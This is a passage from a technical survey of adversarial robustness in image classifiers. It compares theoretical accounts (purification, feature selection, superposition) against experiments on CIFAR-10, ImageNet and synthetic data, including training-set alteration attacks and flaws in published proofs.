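In the example with 10,004 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the attacker raises the strong means from 1.5 to 1.6 and the weak ones from 0.05 to 0.15. Adversarial training with budget 0.1 then gives weights of 1.5 on the strong coordinates and 0.05 on the weak ones. This classifier has a robust accuracy above 99.99% on the altered data, so the defender sees nothing wrong during training. On unaltered data its robust accuracy is 0.2%, compared with 99.7% if the attacker had not interfered.

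A larger training budget repairs the damage. The table gives robust accuracy on unaltered data at a test budget of 0.1.

| Training budget | Strong weights | Weak weights | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| 0.12 | 1.48 | 0.03 | 6% |
| 0.13 | 1.47 | 0.02 | 31% |
| 0.14 | 1.46 | 0.01 | 85% |
| 0.15 | 1.45 | 0 | 99.7% |
| 0.20 | 1.40 | 0 | 99.7% |

Tao and colleagues prove that, in this kind of model, removing all the weak features takes a budget of ε plus their strength, here 0.15. They also prove that a budget of 2ε is sufficient for any data and any alteration of size at most ε. An altered training input lies within ε of the original, and a test-time perturbation moves the original by at most another ε. By the triangle inequality, a network that withstands 2ε around the altered input also withstands ε around the original.

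This guarantee is useful only if training at 2ε succeeds. An attacker could instead weaken every feature by ε. Tao and colleagues show that training with budget ε still finds the robust classifier in that case if ε is at least half the weak signal and below half the strong one. A defender who trained at 2ε as a precaution would be left with a signal of α − 3ε. For α = 1.5 and ε = 0.6, that is negative, so training would return a constant classifier, even though the four strong coordinates alone have 96% robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.6. Doubling the budget is therefore safe against both kinds of alteration only if ε is below α/3.

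The experiments used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 8/255 as both the attacker's budget and the test budget. Robust accuracy is against AutoAttack.

| Training data | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Altered | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Altered | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

The alteration raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as expected if the network relied more on non-robust features. The larger budget restored robustness, but clean accuracy was eight points lower than with a budget of 8/255 on the same altered data and only two points lower than for the network trained on unaltered data. Tao and colleagues add that finding a suitable budget takes many training runs and that large budgets may require more data.

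The attack works only if the attacker controls most of the training set. When 60% of the images were unaltered, robust accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack was 49.2%, close to the 50.6% reached with none altered.

### Estimating signal strength in real data

Applying any of these theorems to photographs would require knowing the strengths of the strong and weak features in photographs. In the Gaussian model, one can estimate the signal strength of each coordinate as half the difference between the class means. With noise of standard deviation 1 and n training inputs, the error is about 1/√n. For a weak feature of strength 0.05, the error is as large as the signal with 400 inputs and a tenth of the signal with 40,000.

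A single pixel in a photograph is rarely a feature. A cat's ear can appear anywhere in the picture, so averaging over images blurs it and makes its signal look much weaker than it is. Measuring the distance between images of different classes avoids this problem, but it only gives an upper limit on the budget at which perfect robustness is possible. It does not identify which features separate the images or establish whether a network can learn them.

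Another approach is to train networks at a series of budgets and see where accuracy collapses. In a linear model, each feature drops out when the budget reaches its strength. If a deep network learns a constant predictor, there may be no signal left or training may have stalled, so one would have to repeat the experiment with wider networks and gradual schedules to tell which.

The results on altered data give a rough estimate of the strength of weak features in CIFAR-10. If the smallest sufficient budget is ε plus their strength, the best budget of 14/255 against an alteration of 8/255 suggests a strength of about 6/255. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under perturbation, the best budget was 12/255, which suggests 4/255. Neither figure measures a single quantity, because real images probably contain features of many strengths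 and the best budget also reflects the loss of strong signal.

One could also measure a trained network's features directly, using the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. For a given neuron, one would find the budget at which the worst perturbation reduces the neuron's average correlation with the label to zero. This method covers only features the network has already learned. It also requires finding the worst perturbation for each image, and a weak attack would make a fragile feature look robust.

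## Whether the training attack finds the perturbations that matter

A weak attack can make a fragile network look robust in a test. It can also undermine adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist only the perturbations that the attack produces. In most of the network theorems, the training attack is much simpler than solving the inner maximization exactly. Training may then miss a robust solution that exists, or a theorem may state a stronger robustness guarantee than its proof supports.

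### The attacks behind the theorems

| Source | Attack used in training | Perturbations that the result covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Any method within the ℓ2 budget | Those of the training attack | Robust |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Fast gradient method | Every ℓ2 perturbation within the budget | Robust |
| Li and Li, 2024 | One gradient step that lowers the true class's score | Every ℓ∞ perturbation within the budget, as stated | Robust |
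| Li and Li, 2025 | Shrinks the signal in the signal patch | Those of the training attack | Not robust |
| Lee and Chung | Shrinks the signal in the signal patch | ℓ∞ perturbations of all patches | Depends on the training inputs |
| Wang, Zhang and Arora | Exact worst ℓ2 perturbation | Every ℓ2 perturbation within the budget | Robust at small budgets |

One successful attack is enough to prove that a network is fragile, but a proof that it is robust has to cover every perturbation within the budget. The restricted test attack in Li and Li's 2025 paper therefore strengthens their negative result, while any gap in the 2024 proof would weaken its positive result.

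The negative results may also depend on a restriction on the training attack. In both noise theorems, the attack does not change the noise patches, although its budget is larger than the typical noise in a coordinate. An attack on all patches could erase much of the noise that the network memorises. In the linear model with few samples, an ℓ∞ attack of this kind removed any benefit from putting weight on the noise. It might also make memorisation harder in the patch models, but the theorems do not establish this. The restriction cannot fully explain robust overfitting, because image networks also overfit when the training attack can change every pixel.

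### Adding another class's strong feature

Before analysing training, Li and Li (2024) state that a robust solution exists. Their Proposition 3.2 describes a network with one filter per class, γ·uᵢ, where uᵢ is the strong feature of class i and γ is a large scale factor. According to the proposition, this network's clean loss and robust error both tend to zero.

The network sums its responses over all P patches, which an attacker can exploit. Besides weakening the true feature in the strong patches, the attacker can add ε·uⱼ to every patch, where uⱼ is the strong feature of a rival class j. The features lie on separate coordinate axes, so no coordinate changes by more than ε.

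The following check is not in the paper. In the simulated data there are 16 patches, one of them strong with α = 2, and the budget is 1.2. Leaving out the common factor γ and the noise, the scores after the attack are

true class: 2 − 1.2 = 0.8

rival class: 16 × 1.2 = 19.2

The network therefore predicts the rival class, with a score 24 times as large as the true one.

The proof in the appendix does not exclude this perturbation. Its bound on the rival's score allows the attacker to add ε in each of the P patches, which gives about γPε. The next step drops the factor P because the paper treats the number of patches as a constant. The proof then compares the total strong signal with ε when it should use Pε.

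A larger α doesn't fix this within the paper's assumptions. Clean training learns the weak feature first only if the sum of α³ over the strong patches is smaller than the sum of β³ over the weak ones. If ε is at least β, the second sum is at most Pε³. The activation never grows faster than the cube of its input, so the rival's score is higher at every scale γ. So when the budget is large enough to erase the weak feature, the condition that makes clean training fragile also makes the strong-feature network fragile.

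The theorem on adversarial training has the same gap. Its last lemma bounds a rival class's score using only the small overlaps between the rival's filters and the true class's features, so it leaves out any feature that the attacker adds. After training, each class has a filter whose overlap with its own strong feature is of order log d, so the missing term is of order Pε·log d. Yet Li and Li do let the attacker add a rival's weak feature when they prove that clean training gives a fragile network.

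The claim that robust error tends to zero depends on this bound, though the argument about which features grow does not. This claim seems to hold only against attackers who cannot add rival features.

With the full attack, weak features can even be safer than strong ones. The next table compares two networks on the simulated data, one using only strong features and the other only weak ones. Each cell gives the true class's score, then the rival's, for large γ and no noise.

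| ε | Strong features only | Weak features only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9, 1.6 | 13.5, 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.7, 4.8 | 10.5, 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.4, 9.6 | 6.0, 9.6 |
| 1.2 | 0.8, 19.2 | 0, 19.2 |

The strong-feature network fails once ε exceeds 2/17, or about 0.12, and the weak-feature network fails once ε exceeds 15/31, or about 0.48. By the earlier growth-rate estimate, training against an attack on the true class alone makes the network switch to strong features at about ε = 0.32. For ε between 0.32 and 0.48, that switch would make the network less robust to the full attack.

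The network would avoid this problem if it took the largest response over the patches instead of the sum. The strong-feature scores would then be 2 − ε and ε, so the network would be safe up to ε = 1. Filters that discard responses below a threshold of 1 would have the same effect. A robust solution therefore exists for these data at moderate budgets, though the network in the proposition does not implement it.

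No network can be robust on these data when the attack budget ε exceeds 1. Two inputs from different classes differ by about 2 in their strong coordinates and by less in the others, so an attacker with a budget slightly above 1 can move both to their midpoint. The simulation has two equally common classes and a budget of 1.2, so no classifier can have a robust accuracy above about 50%. A higher value measured with projected gradient descent would mean that the attack had missed successful perturbations.

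### What one gradient step can detect

Li and Li's training attack would not find the added rival feature, because it follows the gradient of the true class's score, and that class's filters have almost no overlap with uⱼ.

They state that their analysis extends to an attack on the margin, which lowers the true class's score and raises the highest rival score. In their setting, this would hardly help. On a clean input, the rival's filters receive inputs of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The activation's slope is quadratic there, so it is of order 1/d. The attack's step size is d^(c₀) with c₀ below 1, so one step adds an amount of the rival's feature uⱼ of order d^(c₀ − 1), which tends to zero as d grows. The rival's filters respond strongly only after the attacker has added a substantial amount of uⱼ.

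A random starting point can solve this problem because it gives about half of the patches a positive amount of uⱼ, and the gradient in those patches then points towards adding more. Projected gradient descent from random starts, which Mądry and colleagues used, could therefore find a perturbation that a single step from the clean input misses.

The dense mixtures of Allen-Zhu and Li are much easier to detect because they lie in the weights of neurons that are active on the clean input, so they appear in the gradient immediately. The neurons also have a threshold, and the budget is too small to push an inactive feature past it. These two properties help explain how Allen-Zhu and Li can train with a one-step attack and still prove robustness against every perturbation within the budget.

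### Best responses that never settle

Training can go wrong even with an exact attack if the classifier adapts only to the latest perturbation. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues study a game between an adversary and a defender who trains a linear classifier. The adversary chooses the worst ℓ∞ perturbation for the current weights. The defender then finds the classifier that minimizes the support vector machine loss on the perturbed inputs, and the two repeat these moves.

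Suppose two features have equal normal noise, with means of 1 and 0.1 for the positive class and −1 and −0.1 for the negative class, and let ε = 0.3. The best weights are proportional to the means that the defender faces.

| Round | Means after the perturbation | Best weights, up to scale | Adversary's next shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 | −0.3 and −0.3 |
| 1 | 0.7 and −0.2 | 0.7 and −0.2 | −0.3 and +0.3 |
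| 2 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.4 | −0.3 and −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 and −0.2 | 0.7 and −0.2 | −0.3 and +0.3 |

The perturbation pushes the weak feature past zero, so the feature becomes negatively correlated with the label. The defender learns this negative correlation, the adversary reverses its shift, and the second weight keeps alternating between −0.2 and 0.4.

Balcan and colleagues prove that this reversal happens to every feature whose mean is at most ε. If such a feature's weight is positive in one round, it is zero or negative in the next. They assume the features are independent given the label and have opposite means in the two classes, but the features need not be Gaussian. When there are enough non-robust features and the regularisation parameter is large enough, the defender keeps relying on those features, so the weights fail to converge.

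The same game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its move alone. The adversary shifts the weak feature by only 0.1, so the means become 0.7 and 0, and the defender's best weights are 1 and 0, up to scale. Because the weak feature then has zero weight, the adversary gains nothing by shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists in this game, and that every equilibrium has the same classifier, with no weight on non-robust features.

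In the example with 10,004 coordinates and ε = 0.1, the strong weights stay at 1.4 after the first round, while the weak ones cycle between −0.05 and 0.15. The classifier gets only 0.2% of clean inputs right when the weak weights are −0.05, and almost all of them right when they are 0.15. Its robust accuracy is below 0.001% in both cases, compared with 99.7% for the classifier that uses only the strong coordinates.

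The experiments of Balcan and colleagues fit this pattern. On artificial data with many weak features, alternating training gave perfect clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. They also minimised the loss directly, with the formula for the worst perturbation substituted in, which is the problem that the shrinkage rule solves. Direct minimisation put much less weight on the weak features than alternating training did. They then trained linear classifiers to distinguish two MNIST digits, with five gradient steps between updates of the perturbation. The weights changed almost three times as much from round to round under alternating training as under direct minimisation, and robust accuracy was lower.

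With one gradient step per update, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, but adding a second step sharply lowered the robust accuracy of alternating training.

Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, but it has a simple explanation for a linear model. The robust loss is convex, and the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid descent direction (a subgradient) for it. Training therefore minimises the robust loss if it recomputes the perturbation after each small step. If it takes many steps before recomputing, it minimises the loss for a perturbation that is no longer the worst. The result is a strong argument against reusing old perturbations, but it does not show that ordinary adversarial training fails on linear models. For deep networks the robust loss is not convex, so recomputing the perturbation after each small step is not guaranteed to minimise it.

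### When single-step training collapses

Deep networks trained with a single-step attack can undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which they first gain some robustness and then lose it within a few iterations, while still classifying the single-step examples correctly.

A score that depends on one number shows how the attack can miss a weakness. Let the input be x = 1 with a positive label, let ε be 0.5, and suppose that near this input the network computes

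f(x) = 8·|x − 0.75| − 1

The score at x = 1 is 1, so the prediction is correct. The slope is positive, so the fast gradient sign method moves the input down by the full budget, to 0.5, where the score is again 1 and the network appears robust. But halfway along the step, at 0.75, the score is −1 and the prediction is wrong. Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce this shape.

A network has a reason to learn such a shape if the full step leaves a trace of the label in the perturbed input. Consider a version of the patch model with one strong patch of strength α = 4 and 125 weak patches of strength β = 1. At ε = 1.8, the fast gradient sign method changes the weak signal from 1 to −0.8, as long as some filters still respond to the ordinary weak feature. The reversed signal still identifies the class, and about half of the randomly initialised filters point in its direction. With the cubic growth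 rule, and ignoring the attack's effect on other coordinates, the growth factors are

strong feature: (4 − 1.8)³ ≈ 10.6

reversed weak feature: 125 × 0.8³ = 64

So the network would learn to recognise the reversed weak feature first. The filters that detect it are inactive on clean inputs, so they do not affect the next single-step attack. An attack that shifts the weak feature by only 1 erases it without creating the reversed version, which makes most of what the network has learned useless. A robust classifier does exist in this example, because ε is below α/2 and filters with a suitable threshold could separate the strong features. The reversal is the same as in the linear game, but here the network can detect the ordinary and reversed features with different filters, so it can learn one without losing the other.

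Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Overfitting Can Be Induced with Discriminative Non-Robust Features*, tested such features by adding them to natural images. The added features help a network classify clean inputs but are not enough to make it robust. Single-step training then collapsed at much smaller perturbation budgets than on the original images. They conclude that the easy features give the network a shortcut that leads to the collapse. This fits the calculation for the patch model, although the experiment does not show that networks learn a reversed feature.

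### A multi-step attack that still misses the robust solution

A better attack does not guarantee that training finds the robust solution. Gradient descent tends to make networks rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. This tendency, known as simplicity bias, can persist even when training uses a 40-step attack.

An experiment on artificial data with 20 coordinates separates the simplicity of a feature from its strength. The two classes occupy alternating bands along each coordinate, and any single coordinate predicts the label perfectly. Ten coordinates each have five bands with narrow gaps. The other ten each have seven bands, which makes them more complex, but their gaps are three times as wide relative to the range of the data, which makes them harder to attack.

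A classifier that uses all 20 coordinates can withstand ℓ2 perturbations of length up to about 0.62, while one that uses only the five-band coordinates can withstand up to 0.30. Squared distances add across coordinates, so a classifier that uses only the seven-band coordinates should withstand up to about √(0.62² − 0.30²), or 0.54.

The networks were fully connected, with two hidden layers, and trained with projected gradient descent on 6,000 inputs.

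| Units per layer | Clean and robust accuracy of 100% | Clean and robust accuracy of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ε up to 0.1 | ε of 0.2 and above |
| 1,000 | ε up to 0.25 | ε of 0.3 and above |

Wherever training succeeded, the network relied on the five-band coordinates alone. Shuffling those coordinates among the test inputs reduced accuracy to 50%, while shuffling the seven-band coordinates had no effect. At budgets of 0.3 and above, a robust network has to use the seven-band coordinates, but training produced classifiers no better than guessing, and doubling the width to 2,000 units did not help.

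The obstacle seems to be optimisation. Both sizes of network can represent the most robust classifier, so a lack of capacity does not explain the failure. A lack of data does not explain it either, at least for clean training, because 6,000 inputs were enough for the wider network to learn the seven-band coordinates perfectly. Raising the budget gradually, as Liu and colleagues did for image networks, might not help, because training at small budgets would first settle on the five-band coordinates.

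These results limit the selection account, under which a larger budget should move the network from features with narrow gaps to features with wide ones. In the linear and patch models, every feature is a single direction in the input, so a strong feature is no more complex than a weak one. But when the strong features are harder to learn, adversarial training may keep the weak ones while they survive the attack and then learn nothing.

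## What trained image networks show

Allen-Zhu and Li hold that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor discards old ones. Li and Li (2024) hold that it does both. Each result concerns its own artificial data, so only measurements on trained networks can show which account describes photographs better. Several measurements that researchers cite for one account fit the other about equally well.

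### What each account predicts

The usual measure of weight change is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two weight vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the sparse coding model, a clean-trained neuron consists of one dictionary vector plus a dense mixture of length k/√d. If adversarial training removes the whole mixture, the similarity between the old and new weights is

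1 / √(1 + k²/d)

For d = 10,000, the predicted similarity is 0.97 with k = 27, 0.89 with k = 50 and 0.74 with k = 90. The purification account therefore implies a high similarity for every specialised neuron unless k is close to √d.

The selection account requires large changes in some filters, but not a low average similarity between the filters before and after adversarial training. In this account, filters end up along the weak feature v after clean training and along the strong feature u after adversarial training, which suggests a similarity near zero when the two are separate runs from random weights. If adversarial training starts from the clean-trained filters instead, the attack erases most of the weak signal, so the v part of a filter may shrink only slowly. A filter that keeps this part and adds an equally long part along u has a similarity of 0.71 with the original filter. If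 a different filter learns u, the original one may hardly change.

The two accounts make nearly the same prediction about what perturbations look like. Before adversarial training, the worst perturbation follows a dense sum of dictionary vectors in one account and a faint texture in the other, and both look like noise. After training, the adversary has to change strong features, so the perturbation should resemble parts of objects.

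The accounts differ more clearly on adversarial training from random weights. Allen-Zhu and Li expect a network trained this way never to learn the mixtures. The selection account predicts that the network will rely on weak features early in training, with high clean accuracy but little robustness, as in Li and Li's simulation.

### Weights before and after adversarial training

Between 2020 and 2022, Allen-Zhu and Li tested their account on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34 and AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained each network on clean images, continued with adversarial training, and compared each neuron's weights after each stage. Clean training moved the weights far from their random starting values. Adversarial training then changed their direction much less, although it made the fragile network fairly robust. AlexNet's first-layer filters show the same edges and colour patterns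 before and after adversarial training, but with less fine-grained noise afterwards.

A high similarity cannot be due to chance. A filter that covers 3 by 3 positions in 64 channels has 576 weights, and the similarity of two unrelated filters of this size is typically about 1/√576, or 0.04. The result shows that a much more robust network exists close to the clean-trained one. The purification account predicts this, and the result is the strongest evidence for it.

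High average similarity between the weights before and after adversarial training is weaker evidence that the network learned no new features. A cosine similarity of 0.8, for example, would allow the weights to lose a component three quarters as long as the one they keep. An average over neurons can also hide a few filters that changed completely. In a deep network, moderate changes in successive layers can add up, so a late neuron may respond to something new even if its own weights have barely changed.

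Further training from a good starting point usually changes weights less than training from random values, whatever its purpose. A useful control would be to continue training the same network on a different task until its accuracy changes by a similar amount. If the weights moved just as little, their similarity would be weak evidence about adversarial training in particular.

### Low-rank updates

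A later version of Allen-Zhu and Li's paper adds experiments in which the adversarial phase changes the weights only through low-rank updates. A low-rank update to a weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, a rank-8 update has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with 262,144 for an unrestricted one. Allen-Zhu and Li report that adversarial training still works under this restriction.

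The theory suggests why low-rank updates work, although this argument is only a sketch. In the sparse coding model, all the neurons contain nearly the same dense direction, Σ aⱼMⱼ, with only its sign and scale varying between neurons. Subtracting it from every neuron is therefore approximately a rank-one change to the weight matrix, whereas learning a new dictionary of d features would take a change of rank about d. Within this model, success with low-rank updates is good evidence for purification.

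But the patch model also predicts low-rank changes. Apart from noise, every filter in it is a combination of the classes' strong and weak feature vectors, so the change in the filters has rank at most twice the number of classes, or 20 for ten classes. The low-rank experiments make it unlikely that adversarial training replaces most of a network's features, but they don't rule out that it adds a few important ones.

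### How many features a perturbation uses

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the premise that images are sparse. They found that they could reconstruct CIFAR-10 images by combining a small share of a network's learned features. This supports the sparse coding model, but data from the patch model would give the same result, since each input in that model contains only the strong and weak features of its own class.

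The density of the perturbations is more informative, provided that it is measured in features, not pixels. In Li and Li's theorem, the perturbation that fools the clean-trained network covers most of the image but involves only two weak features. In the sparse coding model, the worst perturbation involves nearly all the dictionary vectors. Allen-Zhu and Li found that perturbations against clean-trained networks also involved many features, which favours purification over the simplest form of the patch model. However, if real images contain many weak features, perturbations could also involve many features under the selection account.

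### Test images built from other networks

On artificial data, Li and Li measure what a network has learned by deleting every weak feature, or every strong one, from the test inputs and checking the network's accuracy on them. They call the result feature learning accuracy.

Nobody knows how to delete one kind of feature from a photograph, so for images they construct substitutes. For each image X, they search for another image X̂ that solves

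minimise over X̂: ‖G(X̂) − G(X)‖₂

where G is the part of a trained network that maps an image to its internal representation. If the network was clean-trained, X̂ counts as a version of X with only non-robust features. If it was adversarially trained, X̂ counts as a version with only robust features. Li and Li then trained new networks and recorded their accuracy on both sets of constructed images as training went on.

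The experiments used ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, and the wide residual network WRN-34-10 with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On all three datasets, clean training mainly taught the network to recognise the non-robust images. Adversarial training improved recognition of the robust images and held back recognition of the non-robust ones. The paper's description of these results does not mention a switch partway through training like the one in the simulation.

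This measure is not independent of the claim it tests. Images built to match a clean-trained network contain whatever such networks respond to. When another clean-trained network recognises them, this shows that networks trained in the same way respond to similar patterns, but not that the patterns are weak features of the data, since networks with dense mixtures would also share them. The same problem affects an adversarially trained network's accuracy on images built from another such network.

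Testing a clean-trained network on the robust images is a better way to distinguish purification from selection. If purification is right, the network already has most of the robust features and should recognise these images, whereas if selection is right, it should often fail. Li and Li's finding that clean-trained networks mainly learn non-robust features therefore favours selection.

A clean-trained network could also fail because it responds to arbitrary content in the robust images. The search for X̂ only has to match what the adversarially trained network detects, so the rest of the image is largely arbitrary. In the sparse coding example with k = 27, a component of length 0.14 along the dense direction is enough to flip a typical prediction, even if the network has learned every robust feature. Poor accuracy on the robust images could therefore mean that the network lacks the right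 features or that the arbitrary content misleads it. A test that removed fine texture with a fixed filter instead of a trained network would avoid the circularity, but it would assume that weak features are fine textures.

### Training on constructed images

Ilyas and colleagues introduced this method of constructing images to build training sets. For each image in their robust set, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it to match the original image's representation in an adversarially trained network. They kept the original image's label. They built a non-robust set in the same way, using a clean-trained network.

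They then trained ResNet-50 networks on these sets with clean training and tested them on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The table gives rounded results, with robust accuracy measured at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 95% | 4% |
| Original | Adversarial | 91% | 82% |
| Robust set | Clean | 85% | 48% |
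| Non-robust set | Clean | 88% | 1% |

Clean training on the robust set produced a moderately robust network without any perturbed inputs. The selection account explains this because a network cannot learn weak features that its training images do not contain.

The purification account fits these results less well. In the sparse coding model, clean training adds dense mixtures even though every feature is robust, so clean training on images built only from robust features should also add them and leave the network fragile. The robust accuracy of 48% after such training suggests that mixtures are not the only cause of fragility. But adversarial training gives 82%, and new mixtures could explain part of the difference.

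Later work weakened the evidence for selection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that networks clean-trained on robust features are largely non-robust under AutoAttack. If most of the apparent robustness came from a weak test attack, the result fits purification. It would also fit selection if the robust set still contained some non-robust features, which is possible because the method for constructing the set is imperfect.

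A better-known experiment by Ilyas and colleagues used mislabelled images. They perturbed each training image until a network trained on clean images assigned it to another class, then used that class as its label. To a person, nearly all the new images look wrongly labelled. When the new classes were chosen at random, a network trained on these images still classified about 63% of ordinary test images correctly. When every image of one class received the same new class, so that its strong features consistently predicted the wrong label, accuracy was still about 44%, compared with 10% for guessing.

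The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help classify new, unperturbed images, so not every adversarial perturbation exploits a quirk of one particular network. Both models are consistent with this result. In the patch model, the perturbation inserts the weak feature of the new class, and the network learns that feature. In the sparse coding model, the perturbation moves the input along the dense direction towards its new label. By the earlier estimate for σ = 1, a network that learns only this direction would correctly classify about 75% of clean inputs from two classes.

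*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also found non-robust features of little use in other kinds of training, such as contrastive learning and reconstructing hidden parts of an image. Robust and natural features carried over much better. Non-robust features may therefore be useful mainly for supervised classification, which would make them shortcuts for one kind of training. The dense direction would fit this description, because gradient descent adds it only through its correlation with labels. Weak textures that belong to an object, by contrast, should also be useful for reconstruction.

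### Features that share directions

Another explanation of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not orthogonal. This works if few features are active at a time. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one.

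Their basic model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and tries to reconstruct them. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how much superposition helps an adversary. Suppose the 100 directions have length 1 and are spread as evenly as possible in the 20 dimensions. The squared overlaps of one direction with the other 99 then sum to 100/20 − 1 = 4, so a typical overlap is about 0.2. One other feature active with strength 1 adds only about 0.2 to the reading of the target feature, which a negative bias can remove. An adversary who spreads a perturbation of length ε over all the features, in proportion to their overlaps, changes the reading by √5·ε (about 2.2ε). Without superposition, the change would be at most ε. In general, superposition multiplies the largest possible change by the square root of the number of features per dimension.

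This resembles an attack on dense mixtures. In both cases, many tiny contributions cancel or stay small on ordinary inputs, and an adversary lines them up. But the cause is different, because Allen-Zhu and Li's dictionary vectors are orthogonal and their network has more neurons than features, so it doesn't need superposition and is still fragile. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. It traces how correlations in the inputs determine the arrangement of the features, which determines which perturbations succeed. This would explain why attacks transfer between networks trained on similar data. The paper confirms these predictions in controlled settings where a narrow layer forces superposition.

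### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis varied superposition in their basic model by changing how often each feature is present, from always to one time in ten, across 30 networks. Rarer features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. With attacks that target one output feature at a time, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Their measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension, computed from the squared weights. (The formula as printed divides by the number of features, but the threshold of 1 that they give for superposition makes sense only if it divides by the number of hidden units.)

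They also trained the same kind of network on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. Adversarial training reduced superposition at a given level of feature rarity. In the networks they compared in detail, it about halved the average overlap between features, but the pattern of which features overlapped stayed very similar. This seems much like purification, although the theory behind it is different.

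Two of Gorton and Lewis's observations do not fit a simple link between the amount of superposition and vulnerability. Vulnerability fell temporarily when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others. The basic model also measures vulnerability by reconstruction error, so it has no labels or decision boundary.

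For photographs, they examined ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the true features of such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned set. They take a larger reconstruction error, at the same number of active directions, as a sign of more superposition. The networks trained with larger budgets had smaller errors. (The layer widths given in the paper are those of the larger ResNet-50, so it is not entirely clear which network the measurements describe.)

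The two older accounts each suggest another change that would reduce the error, although Gorton and Lewis say they can think of none. If adversarial training discards many weak features, the activations may occupy fewer dimensions and become easier to reconstruct, even if the remaining features share directions as much as before. If it removes dense mixtures, each neuron responds to fewer things, which may also make the activations easier to reconstruct. The finding therefore fits all three accounts. It also covers only one direction of cause and effect, because nobody has a method for changing superposition in a real network and observing the effect on robustness.

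The autoencoders also show how many features an attack activates. The table gives the average number of active features per image, from the network's first convolutional layer to its last stage.

| Part of the network | Clean images | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
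| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The jump to 351 features would be expected if a strong attack lines up many small contributions, so it supports superposition and purification more than the exchange of one weak feature for another. But the single-step attack also fools many clean-trained networks and raises the count in the last stage by less than 2%, so a successful attack apparently doesn't need to activate many features. Gorton and Lewis compare attacked images only with clean ones. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control, because unfamiliar inputs of any kind may activate more features.

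A 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes the work of Gorton and Lewis as a workshop-track preprint and notes that evidence from trained networks relies on proxies. Their experiments in the basic model are good evidence that superposition can cause fragility, but their ImageNet experiments are consistent with many explanations.

### The price in clean accuracy

The accounts differ on whether robustness should reduce clean accuracy. In the data models of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Li and Li, a network can become robust without losing clean accuracy. Under superposition, a network that becomes robust by spreading its features further apart can represent fewer of them, so its clean accuracy should fall.

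Adversarially trained image networks usually lose clean accuracy. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, it fell from 95% to 91%. This counts against pure versions of both Li and Li's and Allen-Zhu and Li's models. It fits both superposition and the model of Tsipras and colleagues, in which weak features correct the errors of a strong one. Changing the network's width could distinguish between the two. The loss should shrink as the network widens if it comes from limited capacity, but some should remain at any width if the discarded features contain information that the robust ones lack.

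Larger networks are more robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 network with about 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ResNet-18 of Tao and colleagues, trained and tested at the same budget, reached 47%. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness depends on network size and on the amount and quality of synthetic training images. The benefit of larger networks fits the superposition account and Lee and Chung's finding that larger networks leave fewer training images unlearnable, while the benefit of more data fits the theorems on sample size.

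They extrapolate that this approach would reach at most about 90% robust accuracy, and they estimate from a small study that people would also level off near there. They say this is because some attacked images no longer show their original class. In the terms of the artificial models, an attack with a budget of 8/255 removes all the signal from those images, and neither a larger network nor a better attack during training would restore it.
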